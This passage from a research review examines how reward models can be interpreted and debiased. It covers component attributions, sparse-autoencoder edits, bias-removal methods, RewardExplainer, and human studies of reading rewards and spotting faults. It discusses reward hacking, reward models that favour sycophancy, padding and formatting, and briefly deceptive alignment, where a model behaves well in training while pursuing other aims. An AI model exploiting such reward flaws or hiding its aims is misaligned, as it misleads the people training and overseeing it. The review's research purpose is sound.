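Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, and there are only three correlations for each model, so they are much weaker evidence than 695 pairs would provide. Swapping all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, which may be why Nadaf tested so few. Nadaf acknowledges this small sample in the limitations section. The six examples show that shares can be a bad guide to effects, but they are too few to show how often this happens or whether large shares tend to go with small effects.

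Nadaf attributes this to backup pathways in the network. In an invented example, component A adds 4 to the reward for a polite answer and nothing for a rude one. Component B runs later and also adds 4 for a polite answer, but only if A has added nothing. For a polite answer, A therefore contributes 4 and B contributes 0.

| Components given their activity from a rude answer | Reward for the polite answer |
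|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| A | 4, because B takes over |
| B | 4 |
| A and B | 0 |

A supplied the whole reward for this answer, but disabling A would not stop the model from rewarding politeness, because B would supply the reward instead. Swapping one component at a time is also misleading, because it makes both A and B look irrelevant. An early component's share of the reward can understate its effect. If a component in the first layer supplies the information that A and B both use, its own share may be 0, yet swapping it would remove the entire reward.

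Backups probably aren't the whole explanation, however, because only the rescaling and the weighted sum come after the last MLP, so no later component could take over from it. The last MLP may add about the same large amount to both answers, giving it a large share of each score but little influence on which answer wins. If the published shares already measure the difference between the answers, swapping the last MLP should change the reward by roughly its share, and an effect near zero would suggest a problem with the swap. Testing the backup explanation would require swapping several components together, which Nadaf didn't do in the main experiments.

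The same caution applies less strongly to SARM's weights. SARM's features feed directly into the final sum, so changing a weight changes the score by exactly the amount the formula gives. But the weight doesn't show how the score would change if someone rewrote the text, because another feature might become active instead. If a model had two features for politeness, setting one weight to zero would also leave part of the preference in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, lists duplicated features among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with features that change with the random seed used in training.

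### Probes that disagree with the weights

Nadaf also tested both models for common biases by comparing the scores of paired texts, such as a confident and a less confident version of an answer. The table gives the size of each effect relative to the spread of the scores, and a positive number means the model scored the biased version higher.

| Bias | Skywork | ArmoRM | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
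| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

Two pairs can produce almost any effect size if their scores happen to be similar, so the effect of −11.92 can't be interpreted as enormous, as it would be in a proper study. Nadaf describes the built-in probes as diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends using 10 to 30 times as many.

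In a second analysis, Nadaf looked for the same kinds of preference inside the network. He compared texts with and without a quality such as agreement, found the direction in which $h$ differed, and measured how closely that direction matched the reward weights $w$. In the Skywork model, agreement matched best, at 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. Verbosity and confidence also matched positively, at 0.32 and 0.26. Adding the agreement direction inside the network raised the reward.

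The Skywork model appears to reward agreement, verbosity and confidence according to its internals, but to penalise sycophancy, length and confidence according to the probes. This isn't a strict contradiction, because agreement and sycophancy aren't quite the same and the probes are tiny. But all six directions that Nadaf tested had positive matches, including hedging, which is nearly the opposite of confidence. Perhaps the directions all contain something more general that the model rewards, such as fluent writing. Someone who relied on the matches alone might try to remove a preference for agreement that the model doesn't have.

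Several of the most relevant experiments in the paper are only proposals. Nadaf hasn't yet used a sparse autoencoder to split either model's reward, or edited the weights to remove a bias. The most ambitious proposal is to deliberately leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the library to predict which quality an agent will exploit, and then train the agent to check the prediction. This would test a prediction made before any failure, which neither the paper nor the inspections of reward trees have done.

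### Removing a formatting bias

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited features to stop reward models from favouring answers with headings, bold text and lists. They had a language model write 500 answers in two versions that differed only in formatting, then looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They set the ten best candidates to zero whenever the reward model scored a text.

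The table shows the average percentage of pairs that the six tested reward models, all built on Llama 3.1, ranked correctly. It also includes a simpler method, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain texts from the network's activity.

| Which answer has richer formatting | Original | Ten features set to zero | Average difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1 | 83.0 | 41.7 |
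| Neither | 74.2 | 73.1 | 52.1 |
| The wrong one | 46.2 | 53.5 | 60.8 |

As the researchers expected, setting the features to zero made the models do better when the formatting favoured the wrong answer and worse when it favoured the correct one, and changed little when both answers had the same formatting. But a model with no formatting bias should score about the same in the first and last rows, and the gap between them only fell from 42 points to 30, so most of the bias remained. This could be because other features also carry information about formatting, as in the example with A and B.

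The simpler method severely impaired the models' judgement, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that autoencoder features are necessary. That conclusion goes a bit too far, because they subtracted the difference at full strength in every layer they edited, and a weaker subtraction might have worked better. In two of the models, accuracy fell to about 20% in the first row and rose to about 81% in the last, which suggests that the subtraction reversed the bias.

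Finding a feature that detects formatting also doesn't show how much formatting affects a particular model's scores. The researchers found ten such features in a Skywork model and removed them from the other models. In one of these, Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the wrong answer had richer formatting, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the correct answer did, and from 73.8% to 63.4% when the formatting was the same. Both models have these features because both are built on Llama, but Tulu seems to use them for more than judging appearance.

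The automatic descriptions would have been little help in finding the bias. One of the top-ranked features responds to the asterisks that mark bold text, but it is described as detecting sections about the key features of an item, so a search for formatting could easily have missed it. Sun and colleagues found the feature because they already knew which bias they were looking for and had made pairs of texts to isolate it.

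### Choosing which bias to remove

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) starts with a fixed list of attributes, such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, and identifies which of them distort a reward model's scores on a new dataset. It doesn't need data on which answers people preferred.

First, they train an autoencoder with labelled examples so that one feature tracks each attribute. For each attribute, they then find the direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to change as the feature becomes more active, and remove part of that direction from the reward weights:

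$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

Suppose the weights are (2, −1), as in the earlier example, and longer answers move $h$ in the direction (1, 1). Each step in that direction raises the reward by 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 changes the weights to (1.5, −1.5), so the step no longer changes the reward. But a good answer may need to be long, so removing the whole direction could also remove some of the reward for quality. The researchers therefore choose $\lambda$ separately for each attribute, within a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose on ordinary preference pairs.

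For a new dataset, one method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each and how much each edit would change the scores. In one benchmark, the edits chosen this way included the most useful one in 86% of cases.

The researchers tested five reward models on three sets of pairs designed to expose bias. The table shows the average percentage of pairs that the models ranked correctly. The second column uses the autoencoder's own direction for the feature, $d_i$, and the others use $C$.

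| Test set | Original | One edit along $d_i$ | One edit along $C$ | Several edits along $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 33.2 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 67.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

On average, several edits beat two methods that retrained the reward model, but the models reached only 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, about as good as guessing.

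The second column is the most important for structural inspection. Editing along a feature's direction $d_i$ hardly reduced the bias, even though comparing $d_i$ with the weights $w$, as in the split described earlier, is the natural way to check whether the feature raises or lowers the reward. This may be partly because an attribute such as length affects $h$ in many directions, and $d_i$ is only one of them. The features also needed labelled examples to match their names even moderately well. Their average correlation with the attributes was 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching features from an ordinary autoencoder.

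Nadaf had asked whether editing a reward model would also change the behaviour of a policy trained on it. Here it did. The researchers trained two small language models on a reward model before and after editing it, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers:

| Language model | Reward used for training | Average words | Quality, 1 to 10 | Unnecessary verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 274 | 4.24 | 0.53 |
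| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 4.53 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 301 | 3.85 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 4.01 | 0.55 |

The original reward made both models wordier, and the edited reward mostly prevented this without lowering quality. Sycophancy also fell. The judge is a language model and may have its own biases, but the word counts don't depend on it.

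This is the strongest demonstration so far that a change inside a neural reward model can change behaviour in the intended way, but the method can't find a bias that isn't on the list. If a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mention a particular brand, the method might accidentally reduce that bias where it overlapped with confidence or length, but it wouldn't reveal it.

Reward models are also a minor topic in interpretability research. The review by Barez and colleagues is well over 100 pages long, but its table of contents lists no section on reward models. Its introduction mentions RLHF as a behaviour-based safety measure that isn't robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Interpreting the reward model wouldn't reveal deceptive alignment, because the hidden aims would be in the policy.

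## Whether people can judge a reward by reading it, and how testing compares

In nearly all the cases so far, the people reading a reward model had also built it. Anyone else has to understand its rules, work out what an agent would do under them, and notice where that differs from what people want. A reader can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. For example, the rules of the RoboCar tree are easy to follow, but because the highest reward is at the goal, a careful reader could still wrongly expect the agent to drive well.

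### Understanding a reward on the page

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) planned an experiment to test which of six kinds of explanation best help people understand a reward. Three describe the reward itself, by showing all its features and weights, only some of them, or a few broader concepts that combine them. The other three show behaviour, such as the best and worst trajectories under the reward. None of the six presents the reward as a tree, and the experiment covers only linear rewards, in which each feature has a single weight. Sanneman and Shah warned that even with linear rewards, people might understand every weight and still be unable to work out a plan from them. They expected descriptions of the reward to work better than demonstrations in simple tasks, but worse in complex ones.

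*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that the more features a reward had, the more mental effort people reported and the less they understood. But showing them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, which counts against the prediction about demonstrations. Combining features into broader concepts was the next most effective, and it reduced the effort when there were many features.

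This is moderately encouraging for reward trees, which also show the reward directly. But a linear reward lists each feature once, while a feature's effect in a tree can depend on the branch.

A later experiment measured how much people lose when they see a simplified picture of a reward. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) gave each square of a 5-by-5 grid a reward between −1 and 1. They grouped the squares into one to eight coloured regions and showed people only this heat map. A map with more regions is more complex. Its distortion is the average squared error when someone predicts each square's reward from its region. For example, if two squares worth 0.2 and 0.8 share a region, the best single guess is 0.5 and the distortion is 0.09.

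The researchers measured understanding in two ways. People ranked a set of features by importance, and their score was the number of pairwise comparisons they shared with the true ranking, divided by the number of different comparisons in the two rankings together. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, they share two comparisons out of four and score 0.5. People also drew the path that they thought would earn the most reward, which the researchers scored as

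$$1 - \frac{R(\text{best path}) - R(\text{person's path})}{R(\text{best path}) - R(\text{worst path})}$$

If the best path earns 4, the worst −4 and the person's path 2, the score is 0.75.

Fifty-one people took the grid survey, and the researchers excluded six for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. The table shows rank correlations for a grid where reward falls steadily with distance from one square and for a grid with random rewards.

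| Grid | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and path score | Complexity and reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |

People unsurprisingly understood less from misleading maps, since the researchers deliberately made some of them uninformative, such as vertical strips that had little to do with the reward. The more useful finding is that an error measure calculated in advance predicts how much people will understand from a map.

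In a second survey, completed by 47 people, the reward depended on how blue a colour was. Distortion again predicted how well people ranked the features, but it didn't significantly predict how good their paths were. The researchers suspect that the more complicated pictures caused this. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) also found that how well a person's idea of a reward matches an agent's actual reward has two distinct components, one for features and weights and one for the behaviour they lead to, so someone can do well on one and badly on the other.

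Trees also divide situations into regions with one reward each, so the same measures apply to them. A tree has no distortion if the agent trains on the same output that people read. If the agent trains on the soft output while people read the hard one, researchers could calculate the distortion before showing the tree to anyone. But the heat maps had at most eight regions and the aircraft trees had around 20 leaves, so the surveys don't show how well people would read trees of that size.

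### Noticing that a rule is wrong

The participants in these surveys only had to learn what a reward was, without judging whether it was the right one. Siu, Leahy and Mann studied something closer to that judgement in *STL* (2023). They asked people to check whether a system that obeyed a set of rules would stay safe and complete its task. The rules were written in temporal logic, a precise language for rules about time, such as "don't enter the red zone before picking up the key".

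The results did not support the common belief that people can easily interpret such specifications. Experts in formal methods also tended to overestimate how interpretable the specifications were. Temporal logic is probably harder to read than a reward-tree condition such as "altitude below 50", so people might do better with a small reward tree. But overconfidence is a concern for reward trees too, because in most of the studies described so far, the researchers themselves judged whether their trees and plots were readable.

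*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also tested decision trees as explanations, in tasks people did with an agent's help. It compared them with several other formats, including ordinary language, and with no explanation. The results favoured counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have happened if something had been different. But the trees weren't reward functions, and helping someone work with an agent is different from helping them find a fault in its reward. None of these experiments asked people to judge a reward tree.

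### A short exam for a reward

Behavioural tests avoid some of the difficulty of reading a reward, because a tester only has to say which of two outcomes is better. Value alignment verification is meant to make such a test as short as possible. A person who knows what they want asks a robot a few questions, chosen so that a robot with the wrong values will answer at least one incorrectly.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per minute and $c$ points per metre of grass it crosses. The person's own value of $c$ is 1, but they don't know the robot's.

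| Route | Minutes | Metres of grass | Robot's total | Person's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Shortcut | 6 | 2 | −6 − 2c | −8 |
| Straight across | 5 | 6 | −5 − 6c | −11 |

The person wants the robot to take the shortcut. The robot prefers the shortcut to the pavement if $c$ is below 2, and to going straight across if $c$ is above 0.25. Two questions are therefore enough to check any value of $c$. A third question, comparing the pavement with going straight across, would make the test worse, because a robot with $c$ at 0.5 would get it wrong even though it would take the right route.

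This efficiency depends on knowing the form of the reward. If the robot also earned points for passing a bakery, it could answer both questions correctly and still take a bad route in another town. The test is also harder to design if the person can't write down their reward or can see only the robot's actions. In those cases, researchers have used approximate tests and rules of thumb, mostly in small grid worlds and a driving simulator.

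An agent can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) have the agent explain the reward it has learned for a situation, and a tester accepts or rejects the explanation. For example, a self-driving car's training data might include dogs only when they are with people. A reward that protects people but ignores dogs would then give sensible scores throughout the data. An explanation that gives dogs a low weight would reveal the problem before the car meets an unaccompanied dog. If the tester rejects an explanation, the agent offers others and uses the feedback to improve the reward. The researchers report that this worked in five domains, but the tester has to know what makes an explanation good.

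### Runs that might have happened

A program can search for informative test cases so that a person doesn't have to think of them. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert pair a piece of an agent's trajectory with an alternative that starts in the same state. The person sees both pieces and the average reward per step for each. If driving straight earns 4 and swerving towards the other lane earns 2, the person might guess that the reward discourages swerving.

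The program gives priority to pairs with a large difference in reward, since these show more clearly what affects the reward. It also gives priority to alternatives that are short, realistic, close to the original and different from the pairs already shown, and to moments when the agent's choice matters a lot.

The researchers tested the method in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They used a neural network in place of a human reader, training it on 800 pairs and then having it predict the rewards of pieces it hadn't seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so they accounted for at most 36% of the variation. The network predicted better after training on pairs found by the most thorough search than after training on random pairs.

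The network may be a poor guide to how well people would do. It received 46 ready-made measurements of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object, while a person would have to notice these things unaided. A person is also unlikely to study 800 pairs. But people know what fires and rescues are, so they might need far fewer examples. The researchers tested only one reward function, which was noisy, and recommend a study with human users.

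### Editing a text to test a suspected cause

*RewardExplainer* applies a similar idea to text, using the editable reasons described earlier. The explainer, the language model that suggests these reasons, is given which of the two answers scored higher. To test a reason, another language model adds the quality it names to the lower-scoring answer and removes that quality from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The researchers trained the explainer to favour reasons that passed the test over those that failed.

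They tested three suggested reasons for each of 300 new pairs of answers. The table shows the percentage of reasons that passed both edits. The fixed-list method chooses from qualities people defined in advance.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Best RewardExplainer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.05 | 35.57 | 48.44 |
| Skywork | 23.10 | 35.00 | 41.43 |
| RM-Mistral | 19.22 | 38.11 | 45.32 |

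Even the best version was wrong, or at least unconfirmed, more than half the time. Passing is also fairly easy, because even a tiny change in the right direction counts. If irrelevant edits were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about a quarter of them would pass in both directions by luck. The actual share might differ, and finding it would require testing some irrelevant edits.

The explanations did much better on another measure. For FsfairX, a language model given one reason and both answers identified the higher-scoring answer 91.56% of the time. This test is much easier because the explainer knows which answer won, and any real difference between the two answers will identify the winner whether or not it affected the score. The gap between 91.56% and 48.44% illustrates how an explanation can describe a preference accurately without giving its cause.

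Even an edit that raises the score may not isolate the cause. One prompt asks why cattle can fly, and a suggested reason that one answer is better than the other is that it responds directly to the question. To add this quality, the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a muddled answer, and the answer's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the new sentence also made the answer more accurate, which could account for much of the rise.

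Another example shows why reading an explanation may not be enough to reveal a fault. The prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is −1. RM-Mistral gave a score of 4.8 to a worked solution ending in 24 and a score of 2.4 to a bare answer of 4, although both are wrong. One reason that passed both edits is that the higher-scoring answer explains its steps. Most people who read only that reason would approve of the reward. They would have to see the example to notice that the model was rewarding false working.

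### From suspected bias to repair

The researchers also used the explainer to look for biases. They kept reasons that passed both edits and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, then had a language model group and filter these reasons. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, this produced six suspected biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, sounding decisive, and adding precise statements of uncertainty.

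The method doesn't use a fixed list of biases, but the prompt that produced the explainer's initial training examples mentions unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts. Three of the six biases closely match these. Some of the others may not be faults in every case. For example, a precise statement of uncertainty is misleading if the writer invented the numbers, but useful if the numbers are right.

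To reduce the biases, the researchers added them to answers that people had rejected and trained each reward model to keep preferring the other answer. Half of the training pairs were modified this way, and the rest were ordinary preference pairs. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both test whether a reward model resists misleadingly appealing answers.

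| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

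Ordinary pairs produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs helped most on JudgeBiasBench, where they raised FsfairX's score by 5.3 points and RM-Mistral's by 4.4 points more than ordinary pairs did. They made almost no difference to Skywork. Scores on a general test of judgement changed by less than 2 points. So the suspected biases helped repair two of the three models, even though the explainer's individual reasons were often unreliable. Language models wrote the edits and judged the explanations, so the results don't show whether people would find the explanations helpful.

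### Reading and testing compared

Reading a tree takes very little work once the tree exists. Behavioural tests can be run without training an agent, and scoring a few chosen inputs takes little compute, but finding good inputs may take much more. The most thorough search for counterfactual trajectories took about 15 seconds per pair, or more than three hours for 800 pairs, and also needed a trained agent. Training the smaller versions of RewardExplainer took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor, and another model also had to write thousands of edits.

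A threshold tree covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone chose. But this advantage helps a reader spot a bad rule more than it helps them notice a missing one. In CartPole, for example, anyone who thinks to look for a rule about the track's edge could just as easily start a test run there.

RewardExplainer reduces the need to start with a suspicion because it generates possible reasons itself, but it can only suggest differences between the answers it is given. Counterfactual trajectories can reach states that the agent wouldn't normally visit, but each one branches off from something the agent did, and in the burning-building task the best ones were only about three steps long.

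Testing is better than reading at ruling out false alarms. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) showed how often a reasonable suspicion can be wrong, although they studied text classifiers rather than reward models. They looked for superficial patterns that went with particular labels in the training data, such as the word "never", which often appears in pairs of sentences labelled as contradictory. They then removed each pattern from real examples, while trying to keep the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

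On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they confirmed nine of ten suspected shortcuts in the classifier BERT but only six in RoBERTa, a classifier trained on the same data. On a sentiment task they confirmed none, and training to remove the suspected shortcuts didn't help. Someone who looked only at the data would therefore have raised several false alarms, and different ones for each model.

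A threshold tree avoids part of this problem because a split on a feature proves that the reward uses it. The split doesn't show whether that use is harmful, but a reader can test this by comparing the total rewards of two runs that differ only in that feature.

### A fair test of reading

An experiment could show whether reading finds faults that testing misses. It would need many reward models, about half with planted faults. The faults should be planted through the training data, because a leaf edited by hand might look out of place. For the corridor task, one could fit one tree to data where the goal is always inside the corridor and another, with the same settings, to data where it isn't always inside. Each participant would see only one tree from each pair. The sound models should include some harmless oddities, such as shaping or a reliable proxy feature, so that participants can't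 succeed by flagging anything unusual.

The experimenters would decide which models are faulty by comparing how each model and the true reward rank complete runs in new conditions. A planted fault that never reverses an important ranking would count as harmless. Participants would get a plain description of the task, but not the formula for the true reward or the share of faulty models, and they would not have helped build any of the models.

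Four groups would have the same amount of time per model:

| Group | Sees the training data's description | Sees the structure | Can score runs of their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | Yes | No | No |
| Reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The data-only group matters because people can predict some faults without looking at the model. For example, someone who knows that CartPole's data comes from random pushes might guess that it contains little information about the edge of the track. If this group did as well as the group that read the tree, reading it would have added nothing.

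Participants would say how likely each model is to be faulty and, if they suspect a fault, describe two runs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The experimenters could check the ranking by computing the model's total reward for each run. They would count cases where a participant correctly flags a model but gives a wrong reason separately, to show how often people reject a bad model because of a harmless detail.

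The results should give detection and false alarm rates separately. Suppose readers catch 80% of faulty models and wrongly flag 20% of good ones, while testers catch 60% and wrongly flag 5%. Among 1,000 models of which 100 are faulty, readers would raise 260 flags, 31% of them correct, and testers would raise 105, 57% of them correct. Reading would be better if a missed fault is dangerous and flagged models are easy to recheck, while testing would be better if every flag means collecting thousands of new labels.

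The number of models matters as much as the number of participants. If readers catch 16 of 20 faulty models, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Having more people judge the same 20 models would improve the estimate for those models but reveal little about others. The study should also include different kinds of faults and report missing rules and bad rules separately, because the published cases suggest that reading helps more with bad rules.

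The experiment could continue by asking people to fix the problems they found, then measuring the results as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does. In one condition of its study with a real robot arm, the robot carried out a movement under its current reward before people demonstrated the task. The explanations in the study instead pointed people to the features that needed more guidance. The researchers then trained a reward on each person's demonstrations, together with a fixed starting set, and measured the true reward of the movements selected using it. Because the explanations told people where to look, the study didn't test whether people could find problems themselves, but the same measure could show whether a reader's diagnosis leads to a better reward.

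For text, experimenters could train reward models with planted preferences, such as a preference for a made-up brand. One group would see the named features and weights of a model like SARM, while another would edit answers and compare their scores. The materials could be tested cheaply on language models before people see them, but the reward models should be new, because a language model's training data might include the Chase tree or the CartPole heatmaps and descriptions of what is wrong with them.
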